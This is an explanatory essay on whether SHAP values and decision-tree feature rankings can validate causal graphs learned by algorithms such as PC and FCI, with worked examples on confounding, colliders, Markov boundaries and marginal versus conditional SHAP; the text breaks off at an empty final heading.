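# Whether SHAP and decision-tree feature rankings can validate causal claims drawn from a learned graph

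## Prediction, causation and the practice of checking one against the other

Causal discovery algorithms infer a causal graph from a table of observations, with arrows running from causes to effects. Feature importance methods rank the inputs of a predictive model by how much they contribute to its predictions. SHAP, a popular family of these methods, uses a rule from game theory to divide each prediction among the features. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and its features can be ranked by how near the top they appear, because the questions there apply to the most cases.

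Some applied studies use feature importance to check the results of causal discovery. A researcher has a table with, say, one row per patient and a column for the outcome. A causal discovery algorithm uses the table to learn a graph in which a handful of variables have arrows into the outcome. The researcher then trains a classifier on the same table, finds that it predicts well, ranks the features by importance and sees the same variables at the top. The researcher reports this match as validation of the graph.

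Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, learned a graph from the records of 891 Titanic passengers and concluded from it that sex, ticket class and age were the central causal drivers of survival. In a section on validation, they reported that a pruned decision tree split on those three variables first and that SHAP ranked them highest.

Applied studies also check causal findings against predictive ones. Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for predicting temperature breaks and identifying their causal drivers*, studied an apple cold room in South Africa, where a discovery algorithm and SHAP both identified past temperature and carbon dioxide as the main factors behind the predicted temperature. They called this alignment "a huge milestone", a few lines after warning that SHAP cannot distinguish a cause from a spurious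 pattern like the one between rooster crows and sunrise. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) went further in *A machine learning model for diabetic retinopathy risk stratification*, using SHAP rankings and medical knowledge to fix four variables in advance as direct parents of the eye disease. They then reported that three of the four had "emerged" from the network as direct upstream drivers of the disease.

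Other authors are more careful about causal claims. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of coronary artery calcium, presents its SHAP ranking as a description of the fitted model and disclaims any causal reading. *Advanced analysis of formulation parameters governing encapsulation efficiency*, a drug-delivery study, reports that three causal discovery algorithms agree on some arrows, but treats this agreement as a sign of robustness rather than causal validation.

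### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A falling barometer is a good predictor of a storm, but holding the needle up would not prevent the storm, because both respond to air pressure and neither acts on the other. Philosophers have long used this case against theories that reduce causation to regularity. Papineau (1978) discusses it as a problem for the view that a cause is one of a set of factors jointly and minimally sufficient for its effect. The barometer reading is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but changing the weather would require knowing what causes it.

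The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the commonsense idea that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. A claim from a learned graph that C causes E therefore implies that such a manipulation should change E. A predictive model's accuracy comes from cases that nobody has manipulated, so it can be high whether or not manipulating C would change E.

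### Structural causal models

Researchers usually make the distinction exact with a structural causal model, which descends from work the biologist Sewall Wright began in the 1920s. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) defines the model as a set of variables, each with an independent noise term and a function that computes the variable's value from its parents and its noise. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which may not contain cycles.

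Martin and Haufe's own example has three variables. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast, with a carbohydrate content of C. The glucose reading follows

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population 15% of patients have diabetes, and C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. The graph has two arrows, C → G and Y → G.

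An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into X. Among patients whose reading happens to be 140, the equation implies that about 61% have diabetes. A classifier estimates this probability, P(Y = 1 | G = 140). If the doctor instead sets the reading to 140 by infusing glucose, the share with diabetes stays at 15% (P(Y = 1 | do(G = 140)) = 0.15), because the intervention cuts the arrow from Y to G and there is no arrow from G to Y.

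A direct cause of the outcome is a variable with an arrow into the outcome. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph, since adding an intermediate step can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. The total effect of a variable is the change in the outcome, along all causal paths, when an intervention sets that variable to a new value. Suppose each weekly hour of exercise directly takes 2 kg off a person's weight but also leads to one extra daily snack, which adds 0.5 kg. The direct effect is −2 kg, the effect through snacks is +0.5 kg, and the total effect is −1.5 kg. A claim about "the effect of exercise" or a ranking of features by "causal strength" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which effect is meant.

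### How association travels through a graph

Two variables can be associated without either causing the other, and the graph determines when. A path is any sequence of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries association depends on the variables along it and which of them the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value. Every path is made up of one or more of three patterns.

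In a *chain*, such as rain → wet road → longer braking distance, each variable causes the next. Rain and braking distance are correlated, but among equally wet roads, knowing whether it has rained doesn't help predict braking distance. Conditioning on the middle variable therefore closes the path.

A *fork* has a common cause in the middle: barometer ← air pressure → storm. The two ends are also associated, but the association disappears among days of equal pressure. When one end of the fork is a feature and the other is the outcome, the variable in the middle is a confounder. If the table lacks a column for the confounder, or the model makes poor use of it, the feature stands in for it. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support (2026)* describes predictive models of energy use that gave substantial importance to the number of personnel,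 which varies with size but has no causal link to energy use. The models were accurate on test data but poor for what-if questions, since changing the number of personnel would not have changed energy use.

A *collider* is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, like glucose in breakfast → glucose ← diabetes. In Martin and Haufe's model, breakfast and diabetes are independent, because the chance of diabetes is 15% however much the patient ate. Conditioning on glucose links them. For a patient with a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% after an average breakfast (C = 60) but about 2% after a large one (C = 100), because the food already accounts for the high reading. Conditioning on an effect of the collider can also link them, but more weakly.

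A model that takes glucose and breakfast as inputs does this conditioning automatically. It should do so if the aim is to predict, because knowing about the breakfast moves the estimated probability of diabetes from 61% to either 93% or 2%, even though breakfast has no influence on diabetes.

Two variables are *d-separated* when every path between them is closed. In a structural causal model with independent noise terms, d-separation guarantees independence in the data. Causal discovery also requires the reverse inference, from independence in the data to the absence of an arrow, but nothing guarantees that this inference is correct. Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as relying on two inferences, one from correlations to causal connections and the other from missing correlations to missing causal connections.

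The second assumption is faithfulness, which holds that every independence in the data follows from the graph's structure and none from effects that happen to cancel. Faithfulness would fail in the exercise example if each snack added 2 kg instead of 0.5. The weight lost through exercise and the weight gained from snacks would then cancel exactly, and weight would show no association with exercise even though the graph has an arrow from exercise to weight. An algorithm that drops an arrow whenever it finds an independence would drop this one. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but in a small sample a statistical test can hardly distinguish it from near-cancellation.

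In both chains and forks, conditioning on the middle variable removes the association between the other two. Observations of those three variables alone, however many, therefore cannot show which way the arrows point.

### What the best predictors are

If a model may use every column in the table, which columns does it need? The answer is the Markov boundary of the outcome, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about it. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, collect the two results that matter here. The boundary is the minimal optimal set of predictors, provided that the learning algorithm can approximate any conditional distribution and that the performance measure peaks only when the model gets that distribution right. And in a faithful causal graph, the boundary consists of exactly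 three groups of variables:

- the direct causes of the outcome;
- its direct effects;
- the other direct causes of those effects.

Of the variables on this list, only the direct causes are necessarily causes of the outcome. Effects are included because they carry information about their causes, as a symptom does about a disease. The other causes of those effects are included because each shared effect is a collider. Once a symptom is known, its other causes affect how much of it the disease has to explain. In the glucose example, the boundary of diabetes consists of glucose and breakfast, so the best possible predictor of diabetes from that table uses two variables that do not cause it.

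The boundary also leaves out real causes. An indirect cause can have a large total effect and still add nothing to the prediction once the variables between it and the outcome are in the data. For example, rain lengthens braking distances, but a weather report doesn't improve a prediction of braking distance that already uses the wetness of the road.

A good predictor's choice of variables is most informative about causation when the analyst recorded every feature before the outcome occurred, so that none can be its effect, and no confounder is missing from the table. The boundary then contains only the outcome's direct causes. Predictive accuracy doesn't show whether either condition holds. If the analyst leaves air pressure out of the table, for example, the barometer joins the storm's boundary even though its reading came first.

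Hou, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, learned a graph from 33 clinical variables on 7,333 patients. A nonlinear discovery algorithm classed twelve of the variables as causes of heart failure and eleven as effects. The researchers then ranked the variables by their importance to a boosted-tree classifier, a model that adds up many small decision trees. That ranking had a correlation with the strengths in the graph of 0.89 among the causes and 0.90 among the effects. Hou and colleagues conclude that importance does not distinguish causes from effects, and these figures appear to support them. The labels are only as reliable as the algorithm that assigned them, and a linear algorithm run on the same records wrongly classed age as an effect of heart failure.

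### Three meanings of "important"

Much of the check's appeal comes from the word "importance", which covers several properties. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates them by defining when a feature is *un*important. Its definitions fall under three questions.

A feature is unimportant *to the model* if changing it while holding the other inputs fixed never changes the output of the prediction function f. This is a fact about f, whether or not the model is right about the world.

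Whether a feature is informative about the outcome depends on the data's distribution, not on any particular model. A feature is marginally uninformative if it is independent of the outcome, and conditionally uninformative if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. Breakfast is marginally uninformative about diabetes but conditionally very informative. Rain is informative about braking distance only marginally.

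*Can the feature change the outcome?* It cannot if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x.

A variable's importance to a model, its informativeness about the outcome and its causal effect on the outcome can easily differ. If a table contains two identical barometers but not air pressure, a decision tree that predicts storms may split on one barometer and never on the other. The unused barometer is then unimportant to the model, although it is exactly as informative about storms as the other, and neither affects the weather. A feature ranking bears most directly on importance to the model, while the claims drawn from the learned graph are about causal effects. Using the ranking to validate the graph therefore requires two inferences, one from the model to the data and one from the data to the effects of interventions.

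Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which each gap closes. A feature's importance to the model matches the conditional information it carries about the outcome if the outcome is a noise-free function of the features, the model is that function, no feature is redundant given the rest, and some smoothness conditions hold. A flexible and accurate model may come fairly close to this on some tables, and better data or training can bring it closer.

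The gap between data and interventions is different. If a feature is randomly assigned across all the values in question, it has a marginal association with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on it. Random assignment removes the arrows into the feature, as do(X = x) does on paper, and so removes any confounding. The Titanic's passengers were not randomly assigned their sex, age or ticket class, so even a model with perfect accuracy on the passenger list would not narrow this gap.

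## Stating what the learned graph claims

A reader may take the arrow *ticket class → survival* in a learned graph to mean that moving a third-class passenger into first class would have improved that passenger's chances of survival. But the algorithm may have found only that class and survival stay associated whichever other variables the analyst holds fixed, and the analyst may have supplied the direction. Before looking at any feature ranking, the analyst should therefore write down what they mean by each arrow into the outcome and what supports that meaning. Because an arrow can be read in several ways, it is easy to choose the reading that fits the ranking after seeing it.

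### How the PC algorithm draws its arrows

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, builds a graph from tests of conditional independence. It assumes faithfulness, a true graph without cycles, and *causal sufficiency*, meaning that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) describes its three steps. We can illustrate them by adding a column to the earlier table of breakfast, diabetes and glucose, for an unreliable glucose-meter alarm that is more likely to sound at higher readings.

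1. Remove edges. The algorithm starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables. It tests each pair for independence, at first without conditioning on anything, then conditioning on one neighbouring variable, then on two, and so on. When it finds an independence, it deletes the edge and stores the variables it conditioned on, known as the separating set. Breakfast and diabetes are independent from the start, so their edge goes, with an empty separating set. Breakfast and the alarm become independent given glucose, as do diabetes and the alarm. Three edges remain, all of them meeting at glucose.
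2. Orient colliders. The algorithm looks for trios in which two variables share a neighbour but have no edge between them. If the shared neighbour is missing from their separating set, it must be a collider. Glucose is missing from the separating set of breakfast and diabetes, which gives breakfast → glucose ← diabetes.
3. Propagate. The algorithm directs any remaining edge for which one of the two directions would create a new collider or a cycle. An arrow from the alarm to glucose would make glucose a collider between breakfast and the alarm, which step 2 has excluded. The arrow must therefore run from glucose to the alarm.

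In this example the independences are enough to recover every arrow, including the one from diabetes to the glucose reading.

With real data, the algorithm must use statistical tests at a chosen significance level α. It deletes an edge when a test fails to reject independence, as *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains, so a missing edge may only mean that the sample was too small to detect the association. Lowering α tends to leave fewer edges.

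The result can also depend on the order of the columns, because each deletion changes which variables the algorithm conditions on next. Colombo and Maathuis shuffled the columns of a yeast data set with 5,361 genes but only 63 organisms 25 times. Each run produced roughly 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared under every ordering and about 2,000 under half of the orderings or fewer. The problem is minor in tables with few variables. A variant called PC-stable removes it from the edge-deletion step, and *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists this variant among PC's current versions. An edge that disappears when the analyst shuffles the columns or changes α slightly is a poor candidate for validation by any method.

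### What FCI changes

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. According to *FCI*, a manual page for the causal discovery program Tetrad, the algorithm begins with PC's edge removal, then tests further conditioning sets, because a pair's neighbours may not be enough to separate it when there are hidden causes. It then applies a longer list of orientation rules than PC does to put a mark at each end of every remaining edge. A tail at a variable means that the variable causes the one at the other end, and an arrowhead means that it does not. A circle means that the independences fit both possibilities.

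For a feature X and an outcome T, Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, gives the marks these causal readings:

- X → T: X causes T, possibly through other variables.
- X ↔ T: neither causes the other, and a hidden variable causes both.
- X o→ T: T does not cause X. X may cause T, a hidden variable may cause both, or both may be true.
- X o–o T: the independences settle neither end.

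With perfect tests, FCI would return breakfast o→ glucose ←o diabetes, and glucose → alarm, on the glucose table. The glucose reading still cannot be a cause of diabetes. But PC's diabetes → glucose becomes diabetes o→ glucose, because a hidden condition might be responsible for both.

The arrow from glucose to the alarm keeps its tail at glucose, and FCI's output also rules out a hidden common cause of the two. If a hidden variable acted on both, glucose would be a collider between breakfast and that variable. Conditioning on glucose would then make breakfast and the alarm dependent, but the tests found them independent given glucose. Zhang calls such an arrow *visible*. An *invisible* arrow from X to T still means that X causes T, but a hidden common cause may also contribute to their association.

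An arrow in FCI's output doesn't have to represent a direct effect either. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) interprets an arrow from X to T to mean that X is a causal ancestor of T, possibly through other variables. Tetrad's *Graph Types and Formats* treats visibility and directness as independent properties. It describes a format in which visible edges are solid and possibly invisible ones dashed, while definitely direct edges are thick and possibly indirect ones thin. A paper that redraws all of these as identical black arrows and lists every variable with an arrow into the outcome as a direct cause claims more than FCI's output supports.

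### Methods that score graphs or assume equations

Score-based methods look for the graph that fits the data best, usually with a penalty for extra arrows, rather than starting from independence tests. Because the number of possible graphs grows so fast with the number of variables, many of these methods search greedily, improving one graph step by step. NOTEARS instead gives every possible arrow a numerical weight and adjusts all the weights together, with a penalty that vanishes only when the graph has no cycles. Function-based methods start from an assumed form for the equations. LiNGAM assumes linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, if X causes T, regressing T on X leaves a residual that is independent of X, but regressing X on T leaves a residual that still depends on T. LiNGAM uses this asymmetry to choose the direction of the arrow.

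Both methods return a single graph with a direction and a number on every edge. This output looks more definite than PC's, but the added detail comes from added assumptions. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the graph from DirectLiNGAM, a later version of LiNGAM that is also linear, showed age as an effect of heart failure, whereas the graph from a neural-network version of NOTEARS showed age as its strongest cause.

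### Graphs that no independence test can tell apart

PC and FCI leave some edges without a direction because different graphs can imply exactly the same independences. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) gives the standard example, three variables joined in a line, X – Y – Z. Two chains and a fork fit this line, and all three imply the same single independence, between X and Z given Y. If Z is the outcome, the three graphs have different consequences for anyone who wants to change it:

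| Graph | Does setting Y change Z? | Does setting X change Z? | Features that the best predictor of Z needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Yes | Yes | Y |
| X ← Y → Z | Yes | No | Y |
| X ← Y ← Z | No | No | Y |

The fourth possibility, X → Y ← Z, is a collider, so it belongs to a different class. Colombo and Maathuis state that, in general, equivalent graphs have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose outer variables are not joined by an edge. PC's output puts an arrowhead on an edge only if the edge has the same direction in every graph in the class.

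A model that predicts Z from X and Y would rank Y first and give X no importance in all three cases. A researcher who had drawn X → Y → Z could report that the top feature was also the direct cause of Z in the graph. A researcher who had drawn X ← Y ← Z would get the same ranking from the same data, even though Y is an effect of Z in that graph. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues test the independences that a graph implies in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*. Such tests can provide evidence against the whole equivalence class but cannot distinguish between the graphs in it.

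The claims should therefore come from the whole equivalence class, not from one graph in it. If a paper uses PC but its figure shows an arrowhead on every edge, the reader should ask where any arrowheads that PC did not produce came from.

### The separate claims in one arrow

Reading the arrow X → T as "X is an unconfounded cause of T, with this much effect" combines four claims, each of which can be true or well supported without the next. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) similarly lists causal relations, direct causal relations and the absence of confounders as separate things to estimate from FCI's output.

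| Claim | What it means for X → T | Could a feature ranking bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency | X and T stay associated whichever other measured variables one conditions on | Yes, weakly |
| Direction | X acts on T, and T does not act on X | Not where the independences leave it open |
| No hidden common cause | No unmeasured variable acts on both | No |
| Size of effect | Setting X to a new value changes T by a stated amount | Only once other evidence has settled direction and hidden causes |

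A feature ranking is most useful for checking adjacency. Under faithfulness, every variable adjacent to the outcome belongs to the outcome's Markov boundary, so an accurate and flexible model should use it. If a variable that the graph joins to the outcome has almost no importance in such a model, the edge is suspect, unless another column carries nearly the same information and replaced the variable in the model. High importance is weaker evidence for an edge, because the boundary can also include variables that are not adjacent to the outcome, such as breakfast in the case of diabetes.

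Reversing an arrow sometimes creates or removes a collider, which changes the independences the graph implies and so may change a feature ranking too. But an independence test detects that change directly, and PC has already used such tests to learn the graph.

PC and FCI do not estimate effect sizes. Analysts sometimes add numbers afterwards, as Salgado and colleagues did when they labelled the edges of their Titanic graph with correlation coefficients. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot serve as an effect size until other evidence has established that the effect exists. Importance scores require the same evidence, and those that average absolute values also lack a sign, so a treatment that prevents a disease and an exposure that causes it can have equal scores.

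### One ranking, two opposite effects

Two variables are enough to show why a ranking cannot supply the direction. Let X be the level of a blood marker and T the severity of a disease. Both are Gaussian and standardised, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6. One possibility is that the marker drives the disease:

T = 0.6·X + U,

where U is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.64. The other is that the disease raises the marker:

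X = 0.6·T + V,

where V is noise of the same kind. Both models produce exactly the same joint distribution of X and T, so no number of patients could distinguish them.

In both cases, the best prediction of T for a patient with marker level x is 0.6x. Because the marker is the only feature, SHAP assigns it the whole difference between this prediction and the average prediction of 0. The SHAP value is therefore 0.6x for every patient, and the mean absolute value is about 0.48, whichever way the arrow points.

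Suppose a drug lowers the marker by one unit and does nothing else. If the marker causes the disease, severity falls by 0.6 on average. If the disease raises the marker instead, severity does not change, because the intervention do(X = x) removes the arrow from T to X.

A hidden cause, such as unmeasured inflammation that acts on both the marker and the disease, could also produce the whole correlation of 0.6, in which case the drug would again do nothing. Or it could produce 0.4 of the correlation, with the marker's own effect producing the other 0.2. In both cases, the prediction and its SHAP value would still be 0.6x.

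If the noise were non-Gaussian and there were no hidden causes, the two directions would produce different patterns in the data, and LiNGAM could in principle identify the correct one from the residuals of the two regressions. A feature ranking does not include those residuals.

A least-squares score of the kind NOTEARS minimises has a different problem, which is that it depends on the variables' units. It adds up the variance that the graph leaves unexplained in each variable. In standardised units, the two directions tie at 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. If the analyst records severity on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, the total is 1 + 64 = 65 for X → T and 100 + 0.64 = 100.64 for T → X, so the score now favours the marker as the cause. Stretching the marker's scale instead would favour the disease. An arrow that reverses when the units change should go on the list as undetermined.

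### Arrows that the analyst imposed

Analysts often require or forbid certain arrows before the search begins. The diabetic retinopathy study, for example, fixed four variables as parents of the disease. Another common restriction is to make the outcome a *sink*, a variable with no arrows out of it, as Salgado and colleagues did with survival on the Titanic before running FCI.

When the analyst requires the outcome to be a sink, an ordinary arrow between a feature and the outcome can only point to the outcome. In a graph without hidden causes, every edge at the outcome therefore points into it by construction. The data determine only which features have an edge to the outcome, not its direction. If a paper reports that the algorithm "found" these variables to be causes and not effects, it is presenting the analyst's setting as a result.

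A false restriction can make the graph and the feature ranking agree. In the glucose example, suppose the analyst makes diabetes a sink because it is the outcome of interest. Glucose and diabetes remain associated whatever the algorithm conditions on, so the algorithm keeps the edge and must orient it as glucose → diabetes. A good classifier would also rank glucose first. The graph and the ranking would then agree on glucose as the leading cause of diabetes, although the true arrow runs from diabetes to glucose.

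Time order can justify the restriction, since an effect cannot precede its cause. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) studies how much an analyst gains by sorting variables into ordered tiers, such as the waves of a cohort study, and forbidding arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. In one of its examples, the independences alone direct two of seven edges. The tiers direct two more, and those in turn determine the direction of another two, leaving one edge undirected. So an arrow can depend on the time order even when it joins two variables in the same tier. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) notes that the tiers do not change which variables are adjacent.

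The dates have to show when the events happened, not when they were recorded. A blood test from the year before a diabetes diagnosis comes earlier in the records, but undiagnosed diabetes may already have raised the reading. The order is clear for age at boarding and survival of a shipwreck.

Even when the dates are correct, knowing that X came before T rules out only that T caused X. A hidden common cause is still possible, as when a barometer falls before a storm because air pressure affects both. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (Bang and Didelez, 2025) shows how FCI uses time order. If X came before T, the edge between them gets an arrowhead at T, but a circle at X stays unless another rule resolves it. The result may be X o→ T, which means that X may or may not cause T. The same time order gives X → T under PC's assumption that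 there are no hidden common causes.

An analyst can find out which arrows depend on a restriction by running the algorithm with and without it. An arrow that appears in both runs has some support from the independences, while one that appears only under the restriction depends on whatever justified the restriction. If the unrestricted run directs an edge from the outcome to another variable, either a test result is wrong or the restriction is, and the analyst should find out which before going further.

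For a marker measured well before the onset of a disease, an entry in the list of claims might read: "The marker is adjacent to the disease at α = 0.01 and 0.05 under every column order tried. The direction comes from the dates. A hidden common cause has not been excluded, and no effect size has been estimated." If the marker then comes first in a SHAP ranking, that result bears on the adjacency but not on the direction, which still rests on the dates.

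## Computing a SHAP ranking and reading it correctly

For each row of the table, SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. Averaging the absolute size of each feature's share over many rows gives the ranking. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which applies a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

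### From one prediction to a ranking

In SHAP the players are the features. A value function v(S) gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With p features, feature j receives

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the amount that j adds to the prediction once the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all p! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore j's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known.

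The glucose example has only two features, so we can compute the sum by hand. We use an accurate classifier and a patient with a reading of 140 after a large breakfast (C = 100).

| Known features | Predicted probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Breakfast | 0.15 |
| Glucose | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.02 |

If glucose comes first, it raises the prediction by 0.46, and breakfast then lowers it by 0.59. If breakfast comes first, it leaves the prediction unchanged, and glucose then lowers it by 0.13. Averaging the two orders gives glucose (0.46 − 0.13)/2 = 0.165 and breakfast (0 − 0.59)/2 = −0.295. These add up to −0.13, the gap between this patient's prediction and the average. Breakfast has the larger SHAP value in magnitude, although neither feature causes diabetes.

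Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists the four axioms that single out this formula:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- *Dummy*: a player that adds nothing to any set receives nothing.
- *Symmetry*: two players that add the same amount to every set receive the same share.
- *Additivity*: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

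All four are conditions on v. They do not determine how to define v for a predictive model, and none of them involves the causes of the outcome.

Analysts usually rank features by the mean of |φⱼ| over the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) calls this the aggregate SHAP value and notes that practitioners typically discard features with low values. Taking the absolute value stops positive and negative shares from cancelling. The score is in the units of the model's output. For a classifier, the output may be a probability or its log odds, and the two can produce different rankings.

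The mean also depends on how much a feature varies in the sample. Suppose a linear model predicts blood pressure from independent features, and every coefficient is a true causal effect. A treatment that lowers blood pressure by 10 points but is taken by only 2% of patients has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.39. A habit that raises blood pressure by 1 point and is shared by half the patients has a value of 0.50, so it ranks higher. Even in this ideal case, the SHAP ranking does not order the features by the size of their effects.

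### What the model predicts when features are missing

A fitted model needs a value for every input, so "the prediction from glucose alone" has no obvious meaning. The 0.61 in the table above is the average prediction among patients whose reading is 140. Those patients tend to have eaten more than average, which is partly why their readings are high. If we instead entered a reading of 140 for every patient and left their breakfast values unchanged, the average prediction would be about 0.73.

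The first calculation uses the conditional value function and the second the marginal one:

- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ];
- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], with the absent features drawn from their overall distribution, independently of x_S.

Many papers call these "observational" and "interventional" SHAP. The two give the same values when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method.

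Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional form but computed the marginal one as an approximation. The marginal form is now the most common, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, use the marginal form by default. If a paper doesn't name its value function, the reader has to work it out from the software and its settings.

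For example, suppose the model is f = x1, so it does not use x2. The two features are Gaussian and standardised, with a correlation of 0.8, and the row to explain has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The only difference is in the row for x2. Under the conditional form, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.8, and with it the expected prediction. The Shapley formula then gives:

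- marginal SHAP: φ1 = (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and φ2 = (0 + 0)/2 = 0;
- conditional SHAP: φ1 = (2 + 1.2)/2 = 1.6 and φ2 = (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

Conditional SHAP credits a feature, x2, that the model f never uses. Rozenfeld points out that this doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function v rather than to f, and x2 does add something to v.

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP can also change the ranking. Over the whole population, the mean absolute values for x1 and x2 are 0.80 and 0 under marginal SHAP, but about 0.58 and 0.32 under conditional SHAP. If we add a third feature, x3, that is independent of the other two, so that f = x1 + 0.3·x3, it scores 0.24 under both forms. The marginal ranking is then x1, x3, x2, and the conditional ranking is x1, x2, x3. With the same model and data, a researcher whose graph shows x1 and x2 as the causes could report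 that both are in the top two under conditional SHAP, but only x1 is under marginal SHAP.

### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal form is correct, and that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was therefore better than their definition. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the number without changing the object. Setting one input this way leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, and averaging over that distribution gives exactly the marginal value function. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in the world, because its only causal arrows run from the inputs to the output.

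They support this with the model f = x1, where the binary features x1 and x2 are always equal. Conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between the two features, although the model uses only x1. Their numerical experiments add less support because the benchmark favored marginal SHAP by construction. They fitted linear models and measured how much each form of SHAP differed from "true" contributions, which they defined as the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. For a linear model, this is the formula for marginal SHAP.

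Rozenfeld also prefers the marginal form. He shows that, with two features, conditional SHAP is the average of two attributions, one that assumes x1 causes x2 and one that assumes x2 causes x1. He concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation.

Critics of marginal SHAP object that it runs the model on rows that could not exist. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional SHAP, argues that a model's output has little practical relevance for implausible feature combinations absent from its training data. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that analysts can partly remedy, but it can dominate a ranking. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, construct a model f = x1 − x2 whose two features are identical, so every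 real prediction is 0. Marginal SHAP combines x1 from one row with x2 from another. If the features are standard Gaussian, it gives each a mean absolute value of about 0.80. Conditional SHAP gives both features 0.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that marginal SHAP can represent only direct effects on the prediction. If season affects temperature, temperature affects bicycle rentals, and the model uses only temperature, then season scores 0 even though it is the root cause. They also criticize conditional SHAP because it gives the same answer whether season drives temperature or temperature drives season. They propose a variant that takes a causal graph as an input.

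Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and they tested each on a task that suited it. For the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster, because the conditional ranking gave some of the credit to features that the model barely used.

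The second task is closer to validating a causal graph. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking at each position in the list. Marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

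Both rankings beat random order, but in a simulation that computed the response from the genes. No gene could be an effect of the response, and no hidden variable could act on the response except through the measured genes. A gene could therefore be associated with the response only by being one of the 40 or by correlating with one. Real data don't guarantee these conditions, so the result doesn't show that SHAP can find causes in real data.

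When a SHAP ranking is used to check a learned graph, the value function determines what the ranking is evidence of. A marginal ranking shows which inputs the model relies on, while a conditional ranking from an accurate model shows which features carry information about the outcome, even if the model uses a close substitute instead. Computing both is worthwhile because if a feature's rank differs greatly between them, its position depends on its correlation with other features.

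### Causing the prediction and causing the outcome

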